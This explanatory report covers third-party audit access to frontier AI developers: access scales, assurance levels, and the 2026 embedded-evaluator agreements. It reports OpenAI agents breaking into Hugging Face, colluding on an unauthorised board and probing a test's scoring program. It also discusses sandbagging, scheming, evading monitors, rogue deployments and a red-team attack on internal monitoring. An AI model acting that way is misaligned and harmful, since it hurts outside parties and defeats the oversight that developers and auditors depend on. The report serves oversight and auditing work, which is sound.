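# Third-party audit access to frontier AI developers, and the developer's power to refuse or withdraw it

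## Who audits AI developers, and why access depends on consent

A third-party audit of a frontier AI developer is an examination of the company by people who do not work for it. Frontier developers are firms, such as Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. An audit may cover a model, the records of its training, its safeguards, or what staff did when something went wrong. Some auditors prefer to call themselves evaluators or assessors, but this report uses "auditor" for all of them.

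An audit involves a developer that holds the evidence, an auditor that wants to see it, and everyone who will rely on the result. This last group includes governments deciding whether to restrict a model, hospitals deciding whether to buy it, and members of the public, who cannot check for themselves. They usually have no say in the agreement between the developer and the auditor, and often they cannot read it. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) includes excerpts from the company's contracts with outside testers, but those contracts class their own terms as confidential, so the public knows only what OpenAI chose to publish.

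### Four activities that share one name

People use the word "audit" for at least four activities, and each needs something different from the developer.

Testing a model means setting it tasks and recording what it does. The tester needs little more than a connection to the model, although better tests require better access. For GPT-5, OpenAI had outside groups measure how well the model could work alone on long tasks, whether it would deceive or evade oversight, how well it could plan laboratory biology, and how much it could help an attacker break into computers. It gave them early checkpoints (copies of the model saved during training), and the groups working on biology and hacking also got versions without the usual safeguards. Several groups could read the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. That helped them catch sandbagging, where a model does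 badly on purpose because it has detected a test. Such tests can show what one copy of a model did on certain tasks, but they can't establish whether the company keeps its promises.

Auditing a claim means checking whether the evidence supports something the developer has asserted. OpenAI arranged a version of this for gpt-oss, a model whose weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) anyone can download. The company ran its own experiment to test whether a malicious user could train the model further until it became dangerous in biology or hacking. Outside assessors then spent several weeks reviewing the method and results and recommending changes. OpenAI adopted some of the recommendations and published its reasons for rejecting the rest. Its reasonable argument for this approach was that few organisations outside the big laboratories have the equipment to repeat such an experiment.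 The drawback is that the reviewers relied on OpenAI both to run the experiment and to supply the material they used to judge it.

Claims about conduct are even harder to check. If a company promises to monitor every training run, an auditor has no experiment to review and must rely on records and people. To check such claims, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), proposed stationing auditors inside the companies in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He wrote that they could check "at the level of nuts and bolts" whether a developer follows its stated practices, in a passage quoted in The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*.

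An incident investigation starts with an event and works back to its cause. In July 2026, AI agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own) built by OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Two non-profit research groups, METR and Redwood Research, published findings on the break-in alongside OpenAI's own, as Fortune reported that August in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*. The agents' recorded reasoning, the system logs and the memories of the staff on duty are far more useful to an investigator than a fresh copy of the model, and early access helps because logs can be overwritten.

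The fourth activity, inspecting under legal powers, can look the same as the others, but the company cannot refuse it. Amodei cites banking as a precedent for his proposal, since bank supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's employees. But US federal law entitles the regulator to examine a bank, and the bank cannot send the examiner away, whereas an auditor embedded at an AI developer is there because the developer agreed to it. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs says the comparison is also generous about staffing, since large banks get rotating teams of examiners and METR has six people at Anthropic.

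### The auditors

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), in Berkeley, grew out of the team that tested GPT-4 before its release in 2023. It is best known for measuring a model's time horizon, which is how long skilled humans take to do tasks that the model completes with 50% reliability. Apollo Research, in London, looks for scheming, in which a model covertly pursues aims its developer did not give it. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, helped write the Virology Capabilities Test, which measures how well a model can solve practical problems in virus research. Irregular, a security company, tests how well models can attack computer systems. OpenAI mentions all four in its account of its outside testing.

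Transluce, a non-profit in San Francisco, builds software for searching large collections of model transcripts and for interpreting what happens inside a model. Redwood Research, in Berkeley, works on AI control, meaning safeguards meant to hold even if the model tries to get round them. Others are commercial firms. Faculty, a London company owned by the consultancy Accenture, builds AI systems for clients and also sells safety testing. OpenAI offers to pay all its outside assessors, but some decline, which matters for their bargaining power.

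Two government bodies do similar work: the UK's AI Security Institute, part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Department of Commerce. They can draw on government expertise in weapons and intelligence that private groups lack, but they test by agreement with the developers rather than as inspectorates. In May 2026, the US government announced that it would evaluate new models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release, under agreements with the three companies that officials had renegotiated from Biden-era versions (CGTN, 2026).

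### Why access is a permission

A consumer group can buy a car and crash-test it. Similarly, an AI auditor can open an account and question a model once it is on sale. But by then the public is already using the model, its safeguards are on, and the account doesn't show how the company trained it or what happened during internal tests.

The developer controls the model weights, training logs, incident records and internal messages, which sit on computers it owns or rents. The people who could explain them are employees with duties of confidentiality. An outsider who entered the developer's premises or systems without permission would risk a trespass claim or prosecution for computer misuse. Unless a statute gives the auditor a right to enter or to demand documents (and a few laws now partly do), access depends on the developer's consent, which it can refuse, limit or withdraw. A contract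 may make withdrawal slower or more embarrassing, but the developer must first agree to the contract.

A developer that agrees to an audit still decides how much access to give. By default, OpenAI gives assessors the models and information it intends to make public or put into production. It also provides unreleased information, or versions of a model that will answer any request, when "the evaluations necessitate it", and OpenAI decides whether they do.

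Auditors also don't know what there is to ask for. Amodei conceded something close to this about Anthropic's reports on its models. They run to hundreds of pages, he wrote, but "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". Ball (2026), in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, picked out this line as the most important in his essay for her purposes. An auditor who works only from documents the developer has selected is in the same position as a reader of those reports. This is the main argument for employee-level access, under which the auditor can use internal tools, read documents and talk to staff roughly as an employee in a similar job would. Someone who can search the files may find a document that nobody thought to mention. Employee-level access still needs the developer's consent, and because it is broader, the developer can withdraw more.

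### From invited tests to public pledges

For about three years, outside access mostly meant an invitation to test a model shortly before its launch. OpenAI dates its programme from GPT-4, in 2023. The arrangements stayed voluntary even as governments took more interest. In June 2026, a White House executive order set up what Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA* (2026) describes as a "voluntary framework", in which companies give the government early access to their newest models. Dario Amodei went further in an essay that month, which The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a cold war playbook* summarises. He called for compulsory testing by qualified third parties and for a government agency with the power to block or withdraw a model.

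The attack on Hugging Face ran from 11 to 13 July, and on 20 July OpenAI found that its own agents had probably carried it out, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* of August 2026. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, from the same month, reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a board that nobody had authorised. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated from one another during a test of hacking ability. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR thought they did so mainly to learn how the test's scoring program worked, and less to steal the answers.

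The damage was small, but Amodei argued that a more capable swarm with the same faults could cause a catastrophe. He said that every frontier company should behave as if the incident had been its own, and that Anthropic had had similar though less severe ones. The breach also exposed a gap in the invited tests, which examine a model that is nearly ready for customers. This attack came out of a company's internal evaluation, where an outside group with a few weeks' access to a finished model would have had no reason to look.

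Amodei published his essay on 12 September, three days after the former Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon publicly accused both companies of gambling with people's lives. The first step he proposes is for each frontier company to give "ongoing, employee-like access to a team of embedded third-party evaluators", such as METR. The team would "verify adherence to safety practices and commitments, report incidents", and help judge the alignment (roughly, whether a model pursues the aims its makers intended) of finished models and of "training pipelines and processes". Amodei wrote that "Anthropic is unilaterally committing to this step now" and called on governments to make the other frontier companies match it.

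In a post on X the same day, Amodei put the pledge more strongly, promising outside evaluators "permanent, employee-level access to our systems", as quoted in Formosa Deportiva's *We must slow the pace*. Nolan (2026) also used the word "permanent" when reporting the pledge in *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*, and a later passage of the essay itself refers to "permanent embedded evaluators". The wording will matter if Anthropic ever asks its auditors to leave, because it could end an ongoing arrangement without breaking a promise, but not a permanent one.

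Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, answered within the day. He called a commitment to "independent evaluators with employee-like access" a "great idea" and wrote, "we will do the same. We'll have more to share soon." Financial Express' *‘We must slow the pace’* (2026) reproduces the post. Altman did not himself write "embedded", "ongoing" or "permanent", but "the same" can only refer to what Amodei had just promised, and it seems fair to hold OpenAI to that.

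The third text is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page document of 29 September. President Trump signed it with the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia and with OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, attended the meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. The signatories agreed to four layers of control: internal monitoring, an internal team to check the monitoring, an outside auditor, and an independent committee of the board. Under the text reproduced in Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary*, each company is to "partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator", which is to make "independent assessments of whether the controls, monitoring, and detection are operating as intended".

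Trump called the Accord "morally binding", but no court could enforce it, and Council on Foreign Relations' *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward* objects that it compels nobody to do anything. The signatories themselves allowed that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" later. The Accord also does not provide for a common auditor appointed by the government or a single testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out, so each company can choose its own auditor and method.

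Apart from enforcement, the auditor clause is also weakly worded. It doesn't promise access. The auditor must find out whether the controls work "as intended", but the company decides what the controls are intended to do, so a developer with modest controls that work perfectly would pass. The auditor's reports go to the board committee, and the four layers don't require anyone to publish them.

In the November 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei wrote that Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators and that the Accord had "advocated similar steps across the industry". That is a generous reading of the Accord, because a company could arguably meet the Accord's auditor clause by hiring a firm to spend a week with documents the company had picked.

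## What an auditor can be given access to

Much of the debate about how much access an audit needs goes back to *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024), which distinguishes four kinds of access. Black-box access only lets an auditor send the model inputs and read its outputs. Grey-box access adds a partial view of the model's internals, such as the probability it gives to each possible next word. White-box access lets the auditor inspect the whole model, including its weights and activations (the numbers it computes while working on a particular input), and train it further. Outside-the-box access covers the company's work on the model, including code, training data, documentation and internal test results.

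When Casper and colleagues wrote, outside auditors of closed models had little beyond black-box access. Their central objection is that an auditor can prove a failure exists by producing it once, but no finite number of queries can prove that a failure doesn't exist unless the auditor also knows something about the model's internals. For example, a model might pander to users by adapting its answers to their politics. An auditor who can only chat with the model can collect conversations in which it didn't pander, but one who can read its activations can check whether it represents the user's politics at all. Finding that it doesn't would be a much better reason to trust the model than those conversations.

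*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) defends black-box access as the minimum for an audit. It argues that such access provides concrete evidence about the actual system, works on any kind of model, and gives results guaranteed to match how the system behaves in practice. This position is compatible with calls for more than black-box access. The claimed guarantee is too strong, however, because a model may recognise a test and behave differently, and the model tested may not be the one customers get. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reports that providers sometimes swap in weaker versions when their servers are overloaded, without telling evaluators.

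Since 2024, auditors have mainly gained outside-the-box access. METR's *Featured Research* page lists a review of Anthropic's written case on sabotage by its models (October 2025), an attack on Anthropic's internal monitoring (March 2026), a risk report on several developers (May 2026) and the Hugging Face investigation (August 2026). White-box work has lagged. As of January 2026, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues knew of no outside evaluator who had tried it on a closed model (*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, 2026).

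### The model and its variants

Through the public interface, an auditor can show that the product on sale will do a certain thing, and anyone with an account can repeat the test. A refusal is harder to interpret, because the model may lack the skill, it may have the skill but decline, or a separate filter may have blocked the answer. Query limits can also stop an auditor from running a test often enough to get a reliable result.

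Versions without safeguards remove much of that ambiguity. A developer can supply a "helpful-only" model, which it has not trained to refuse, and can switch off the classifiers that screen inputs and outputs. The auditor can then estimate what the model could do if every safeguard failed. Comparing this version with the one that has safeguards also lets the auditor measure how much the safeguards contribute. Tests of a helpful-only model alone don't establish how safe the product on sale is, and the estimate will be too low if the model deliberately underperforms.

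Raw reasoning text can help auditors detect sandbagging, but it may not match the process that produced the answer. Casper and colleagues cite research in which language models' explanations of their decisions tended not to reflect their actual reasoning. A passage that suggests sandbagging is therefore stronger evidence than one that shows no sign of it. Some developers have also given evaluators a few fixed samples of reasoning rather than the reasoning behind every answer.

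An auditor with fine-tuning access can train the model a little further on their own examples. In several studies that Casper and colleagues cite, a small number of harmful examples almost entirely undid a model's safety training. Fine-tuning can show that a model has a dangerous skill it had not shown before, and what someone who stole the model or a customer who fine-tuned it could get it to do. If the skill does not appear, that is weaker evidence that the model lacks it, because the auditor may have chosen poor examples or settings. Finding good settings can take a developer weeks or months.

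An auditor with access to a model's weights and activations can calculate which change to an input would push the model towards failure, while a black-box tester would have to guess. Attacks found this way often look like gibberish, so a human tester would be unlikely to type them. The auditor can also look inside the model for signs of a particular concept or skill. These methods are still imperfect on large models, and they can't show what the company did with the model. The auditor doesn't need a copy of the weights. Under what Casper and colleagues call "de facto" white-box access, the auditor's programs run on the developer's computers and only the results leave.

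Checkpoints let an auditor trace when a skill or an unwanted behavior appeared in training, and check that the version under test resembles the public one. But the auditor can't tell from them whether the developer has handed over every version that matters. Companies keep research models, previews for partners, and internal tools with wider permissions, and any of these may be riskier than the public product.

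An auditor with access to the training data can check whether it contains the test questions, which would make the model's scores unreliable, and can trace bad behaviour to its source. Researchers who examined widely used public datasets found hateful and child-abuse material that earlier users had missed. Access to the code lets an auditor rerun the developer's tests and look for shortcuts. Neither the data nor the code is enough to predict how the finished model will behave, and the code in a repository may differ from what the developer ran.

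### Records, people and premises

Logs of internal use are the most direct evidence of what models did inside the company. The 70,000 messages and files in the Hugging Face attack are an example. But an auditor can't use logs to establish what nobody recorded, and a developer running thousands of agents produces far more logs than anyone can read.

An auditor can learn from incident records what the company noticed, how quickly it reacted and whether it fixed the cause. The records leave out incidents the company didn't notice, so a short list may mean good safeguards or poor detection.

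Internal messages can show how people made a decision about a release, including who objected, who overruled them, and whether the company followed its own checklist. Brundage and colleagues include approval emails, escalation threads and board minutes in their list of things an auditor might see. Staff may sincerely believe something false, so their messages can't establish that a technical claim is true. The messages also omit what people said in person.

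Staff can explain how a procedure works in practice and, just as usefully, tell the auditor which documents exist. The same list includes formal interviews, casual conversations and sitting in on meetings. A person's memory is weak evidence of what a model did, so the auditor still needs the logs to check it.

Working in a developer's offices mostly makes other kinds of access easier, because a company may show an auditor material on its own screens that it would never send out. Access to data centres lets an auditor compare the computing power a company used with the training runs it has declared, and a large gap may point to an undeclared run. Brundage and colleagues call this compute accounting and concede that it is technically hard. Even done well, it can't establish what a model learned or did.

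### Access levels for model evaluations

Two scales published in January 2026 sort these objects into levels. Charnock and colleagues built theirs for tests of dangerous capabilities. It has three dimensions (access to the model, information about it, and time) and three levels, each including everything in the one below.

| | AL1 | AL2 adds | AL3 adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Queries to the model, its checkpoints and helpful-only versions; reasoning text; filters on or off | Fine-tuning on the auditor's data; control of how the model picks words; word probabilities; filter responses | Full view of activations and gradients; fine-tuning towards a goal the auditor defines; full access to filters |
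| Training data | Topics and sources left out; hazardous topics left in; the model's specification | Nothing | Detailed breakdown of contents and selection methods |
| Deployment | Standing instructions to the model; its tools and permissions | Configuration of tools and data access; run-time settings | Design of the software that turns the model into an agent |
| Internal tests | The company's assertions about its results | Detailed description of methods | Full reports and transcripts |
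| Safeguards | List, design and performance figures | Nothing | Filter thresholds; safety training data; rules on staff access |
| Time | At least 20 business days | At least 20 business days | More than 20 business days |

They suggest AL1 for minor updates and low-risk models, AL2 for releases with a significant jump in capability, and AL3 for larger jumps or when the release decision depends on the result.

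The levels are also meant to clarify a vague term in the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary code linked to the EU AI Act. Signatories must give outside evaluators "appropriate" access, which may mean "best practice", "the state of the art" or "more innovative" processes. Charnock and colleagues match these to AL1, AL2 and AL3 respectively, but this is their own interpretation and partly inferred. For example, because the Code requires access to the least restricted versions of a model, with reasoning text, for monitoring after release, they conclude that evaluators probably need the same access before release. They also warn that a company could meet "best practice" or "the state of the art" and still fall short of the Code.

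AL1 is the lowest level, but it still gives evaluators more time than developers did. Outside evaluators had about a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and Charnock and colleagues found no company that had given more than 20 business days. They nevertheless think AL2 is "clearly within reach", because existing contracts and technical controls can handle most of the security risk.

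More of one kind of access can't fully make up for less of another. A backdoor (hidden behaviour that a particular input triggers) is very hard to find through queries, even for an auditor who has the whole training dataset. Extra documents are little use to an evaluator who has no time to read them. However, access to the model's word probabilities can partly offset a short deadline, because it gives more precise results from fewer runs.

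Authors apply the colour labels differently, which makes the labels less helpful. Casper and colleagues class fine-tuning as white-box access or close to it, Charnock and colleagues class it as grey-box, and Brundage and colleagues, in an appendix, class it as outside-the-box. Charnock and colleagues put reasoning text under black-box access, while Brundage and colleagues put it under grey-box in the same appendix. A report that claims "grey-box access" should therefore list what the auditor had access to.

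### AI Assurance Levels

Brundage and colleagues ask how confident people should be in an audit's conclusions about a company. Their main worry is what they call an abstraction error, where an auditor is right about the part they examined but wrong about the whole. An auditor may find the flagship model well controlled and miss a riskier one used only by staff, or may test one configuration before the company changes it. Two components that are safe separately may be dangerous together, and an auditor who sees strong security around the public product may miss weak security around the weights. Each of their four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) rules out more of these errors than the level below it.

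| Level | Length | Main access | What the auditor can detect | What can escape |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Usually a few weeks | Interface to several versions, filters on or off; reasoning text; some documents; written statements by the company | Dangerous skills that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps between policy and documents | Intentional concealment; undisclosed models; gaps between documents and practice |
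| AAL-2, moderate | At least months | Grey-box access; samples of logs; computing records; past incidents; decision records; interviews across departments | Negligence; cherry-picked results; policies that staff don't follow | Problems outside the sample; hidden training runs; sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | White-box access to all models; detailed logs; continuous access to safety and security messages; authority to examine anything | Most concealment; major undisclosed training runs | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself; collusion |
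| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident logs; inspection of weights and training data; unannounced visits; several independent teams | Deliberate deception, as far as the technology can reveal it | Wholly new tricks; compromised hardware supply |

Requirements for the auditors also rise with each level. One small team that discloses its conflicts of interest can do an AAL-1 audit. AAL-2 requires accredited auditors and cooling-off periods for people who move between developer and auditor. At AAL-3, an oversight body receives the unredacted reports and can inspect the audit. AAL-4 probably requires government involvement.

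In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues rated the best existing practice at AAL-1, and counted METR's review of Anthropic's sabotage report among the first audits to reach that level. The deepest private pilots that they knew of had included queries to the model, helpful-only versions, reasoning text, a few documents, private statements from the company and one staff interview. They recommended AAL-1 as the minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. If someone funded the preparation, they thought AAL-2 could be ready by early to mid-2026, AAL-3 possibly by early 2027 and AAL-4 possibly by late 2027. They labelled the dates for AAL-3 and AAL-4 "uncertain", and these are little more than guesses. Several co-authors also work for METR, Apollo Research or Transluce, which would get some of the auditing work.

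More recently, for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR more direct access to non-public information than in earlier outside evaluations. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) describes employee-level access, which Anthropic and OpenAI have since granted for limited assessments. Such work doesn't fit neatly into one level, because a short audit can involve deep access. In one case, a single METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal systems for monitoring agents. The work took about as long as an AAL-1 audit but involved unusually deep access for that length.

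### One claim, taken through both scales

A developer might claim that no model has tried to undermine the company's safeguards during internal use. The claim covers all internal use over a past period, so one counterexample would refute it, such as an agent that switched off its own monitoring while working on the company's code.

An auditor can't find that counterexample by testing the model through an interface, because the claim is about past events on the developer's systems and each query creates a new event on the auditor's account. Provoking the model into attacking a safeguard would make the claim harder to believe but wouldn't disprove it, and failing to provoke it would make the claim slightly easier to believe. Many more queries wouldn't change this. Neither would access to the weights, which can help show what a model tends to do but contain no record of what it did last March.

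Even AL3 may therefore not be enough. Its internal test reports and transcripts might reveal an attempt made during a test, but none of the three levels includes logs of everyday internal use. The omission is reasonable because Charnock and colleagues designed the scale for measuring capabilities, but a developer could grant the highest level of access and still leave this claim almost entirely untested.

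At AAL-1, the auditor would have the company's written statements. AAL-2 is the first level at which the auditor could realistically refute the claim, because it includes samples of logs, past incidents, interviews and channels for whistleblowers. Even then, a sample could miss many attempts. If the auditor reads 10,000 randomly chosen sessions and finds no attempt, the 95% upper limit on the true rate is about 3 in 10,000, by the standard rule of thumb of dividing 3 by the number of sessions read. If the developer ran a million sessions, there could still have been about 300 attempts, even assuming the auditor would recognise every attempt.

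A sensible auditor would therefore also check monitoring alerts and incident files, where attempts are most likely to turn up, and question the staff who handle them. How much this reveals depends on the quality of the monitoring, since agents that can easily evade a monitor will trigger few alerts even if they misbehave often. METR tested Anthropic's monitoring by attacking it for three weeks. AAL-3 would add detailed logs and the authority to follow any lead, and AAL-4 would add protection against tampering with the logs.

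METR's work for its risk report shows how far such access can go. METR concluded that internal agents at the time plausibly had the "means, motive, and opportunity" to start small rogue deployments, in which AI agents run without the developer's permission, but not to make them highly robust. A tester with only an interface could have learned something about the means, but judging opportunity requires knowing the permissions and monitoring inside each company. The finding makes the developer's claim riskier to accept on trust but doesn't refute it, because METR was judging what agents could have done.

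### Time, people and diminishing returns

Audits with deeper access cost more. Brundage and colleagues estimate, "with very high uncertainty", that an AAL-1 audit costs about $300,000 to $600,000 and an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more, while AAL-3 or AAL-4 could cost several million dollars a year. Deeper audits also take more of the developer's staff time and may delay a release. During a longer pre-release audit, the model may change so much that the findings no longer apply.

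Skilled auditors are also scarce. In *Public vs Private Bodies*, Stein, Gandhi and colleagues (2024) compared nine auditing regimes in other industries. Their rough first approximation is that public bodies in a jurisdiction as large as the EU or the US might need hundreds of employees to audit advanced AI. They propose that these bodies take part directly in grey- and white-box tests, where the information is most sensitive, and leave much of the black-box testing to private firms under public oversight.

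Reading more sessions also brings diminishing returns. In the example above, the auditor who read 10,000 sessions could halve the number of attempts they might have missed, from 300 to 150, by reading another 10,000. Halving it again would take 20,000 more.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members are frontier developers, proposes matching an assessor's access to the question being assessed. Its *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) calls for "rigorous, secure, and fit-for-purpose" assessments and identifies three purposes. Confirmation means checking the developer's own work by repeating its tests, reviewing its methods or tracing its argument from evidence to conclusion. Robustness means testing the same safety claims with methods the assessor has chosen, including attacks on the safeguards. Supplementation means providing expertise the developer lacks, for instance in biosecurity.

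The access an assessor needs depends on the purpose of the assessment. Repeating a test requires a near-identical model and the original prompts and scoring rules, while reviewing an argument mainly requires documents. Robustness work usually takes more hands-on time with the model. The Forum says developers should always provide "only the minimum information necessary", protect training data and weights, and first confirm that the assessor can keep secrets. It justifies the limit on information by the need to weigh what assessors must know against security and the protection of intellectual property. Assessments should be deeper when the risk is higher, so a model far from any dangerous threshold may need only targeted confirmation. The Forum also notes that assessments are constrained in practice because thorough replication takes a lot of time and computing power, and few people combine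 testing skill with deep knowledge of a field such as biology.

There is good evidence that a narrow audit can be worth having. METR (2026) reviewed the part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report that deals with automated AI research, and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Among other faults, it found that a survey about the use of models was little evidence of the overall risk, partly because of its sample size and how its questions were worded. METR did not need access to the model weights to identify these problems. But it did not review whether Anthropic was right to leave out of the report some non-public evidence that Anthropic had shown METR during other work.

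Limiting an auditor to the "minimum necessary" access works when someone can say beforehand what the question requires, as they can for a test of virology knowledge. For the claim about undermined safeguards, nobody outside the company, and perhaps nobody inside it, knows which log or message contains the counterexample. The Frontier Model Forum concedes that documentation "represents intended designs rather than operational implementations", and it excludes "broader AI auditing practices" from its report. Its case for limiting access is therefore strongest for tests of a model and shouldn't determine how much access an auditor needs to check a company's conduct.

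## The terms of the on-site assessments agreed in 2026

OpenAI let two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood work on site after the Hugging Face breach, before it or Anthropic had agreed to host auditors for months at a time. They had two days on site, and OpenAI then invited them back twice, for six days in all, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026).

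The three studied what the agents had done and how they had reasoned and worked together. Mother Jones describes the amount of material as a constraint, but doesn't name any category of records that OpenAI put off limits. To read all 70,000 messages and files during their days on site, each of the three would have had to get through nearly 3,900 a day. They handed much of the analysis to AI agents, which they conceded had "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers". Ryan Greenblatt, one of the three, wrote that these agents often left out key details or were wrong and overconfident.

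Mother Jones reasonably concludes that the study was incomplete, though the visits still produced the best outside account of the attack. Each return visit needed a new invitation from OpenAI, so a researcher who found a lead on the last afternoon could follow it up on site only if invited back.

METR and Redwood separately reviewed the system OpenAI uses to monitor its own agents. The review ran from 21 July to 11 August, and each group sent one researcher. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the researchers could see internal code and documentation and talk to some technical staff. OpenAI escorted them on site, and they worked on OpenAI devices that never left the building. They assessed the system as it stood on or before 21July, although OpenAI was expanding it while they worked. OpenAI later told them that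 it had fixed every flaw affecting its live safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified the fixes. An auditor may be unable to check such fixes if its access ends with the review.

### Anthropic's agreement with METR

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that the company had begun giving a METR team "employee-like access". Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees have company hardware, office space and access to internal systems roughly equivalent to that of Anthropic's risk-assessment teams. According to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, Anthropic also encourages its own staff to share information with them as they would with colleagues working on alignment risks.

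The comparison with risk-assessment teams is sensible because people who assess risk need to see a lot about how a model behaves, whereas an ordinary employee in sales or payroll may see very little. Anthropic says it wants evaluators to understand its systems as well as the company itself does. If METR can see what the company's own assessors see, it can check whether they left anything out of their reports.

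Reuters reports that three categories of information remain off limits: customer data, legally privileged information and the architecture of the models (roughly, the design of the network that the company trains). UA.News reports instead that Anthropic can have this information removed from METR's publications. The arrangement Reuters describes is stricter, because an auditor can still use evidence that it may read but not publish.

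The exclusion of architecture probably matters least of the three for the kind of conduct claim discussed in the previous section. Without customer data, METR can't read for itself what agents did in customers' sessions. Legal privilege could be the most troublesome exclusion. Companies often call in lawyers after a serious incident, and some of what the lawyers gather and write may then be privileged, so METR could be unable to see part of an internal inquiry just when it would be most useful. How much this limits METR depends on how widely Anthropic's lawyers claim privilege.

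METR is one of several evaluators, and Anthropic doesn't treat them all alike. It is developing three tiers:

- In the first tier, an evaluator investigates a narrow question and needs Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio is here. It is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, having published a pilot review of the previous report. Anthropic has said it will consider giving SecureBio wider rights afterwards.
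- Evaluators in the second tier get more information and can publish without approval, apart from redactions. Reuters doesn't name anyone in it.
- The third tier adds employee-like access, with publication rights similar to the second. METR is so far the only evaluator there.

Anthropic is also working with Faculty, the Accenture business, on model evaluations, adversarial testing and checks on whether models behave as intended. Reuters reports that every partnership except METR's is at an early stage, with more limited access, but doesn't place Faculty in a tier. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic pays Faculty directly, while the non-profits it is talking to about pilots would use their own money. Talks with Hugging Face, the victim of the July attack, are also at an early stage.

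Employee-level access also gives assessors a great deal to read, as Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs points out in Global Security Mag. Six people must read risk reviews, training documents, incident reports and test results while also designing their own tests, and he expects them to spend most of their capacity keeping up. The OpenAI visits support his view, since three capable researchers investigating a single incident had to let AI agents do much of the work. METR can choose what to read at Anthropic, which OpenAI's assessors mostly can't, but it will still leave most of the company's records unread.

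### OpenAI's four pilots

OpenAI announced its own programme with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Goodfire is a company that works on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model as it computes an answer.

OpenAI gives assessors access to "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", depending on what each evaluation needs, according to its announcement, quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. It agrees a scope with each assessor and lists what that assessor may see, whereas Anthropic gives METR general access and lists the exceptions. METR can therefore probably open a log at Anthropic that nobody foresaw it would need, while an assessor at OpenAI has to ask for one.

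**Apollo Research** will have six people working within OpenAI for four months, under what Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls "scoped rules of access". They want to know whether models try to subvert their own alignment or control, or that of the models that will succeed them. The agreement turns this into four claims for Apollo to test:

1. Training did not give models an incentive to subvert their developers.
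2. Strong evaluations and red teaming (deliberate attempts to provoke bad behaviour) do not bring out subversion.
3. Models have not attempted subversion during internal use.
4. The reasoning behind subversion would be detectable.

Apollo will report first on training and later on the other three. For the first stage, according to OpenAI's announcement, quoted at length in the blogger thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, OpenAI is to provide selected public and unreleased models, checkpoints, relevant training data, test results, records of how it intervened in training, its monitoring systems and the behaviour they flagged. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that Apollo will also get code and the results of reinforcement learning runs, including rewards and whatever reasoning text is available. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts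 many tasks and the training process rewards the attempts that score well, so these records can show whether it rewarded deception.

OpenAI may withhold information if providing it would be technically infeasible, create a security risk or expose intellectual property. It has agreed not to withhold information merely because it is unfavourable. That promise is useful but would be hard for Apollo to enforce, because much of what Apollo wants to see could plausibly count as intellectual property, and someone who hasn't seen a document can't easily tell why it was withheld.

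The third claim is almost the same as the one the previous section assessed against the access scales. Checking it therefore depends heavily on what OpenAI gives Apollo access to in the second stage, especially whether Apollo can sample ordinary records of internal use.

**METR** has a narrower subject but more freedom in how it investigates. It will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date, including failures that OpenAI's tests and monitors may have missed. Its access includes samples of checkpoints from that run, rollouts (recordings of the model's attempts at tasks) and monitoring records. METR sets its own priorities and decides what to search for in the run, within agreed limits on access and resources. OpenAI and METR have also agreed in principle on a second, broader test of OpenAI's monitoring, but have not yet settled its scope.

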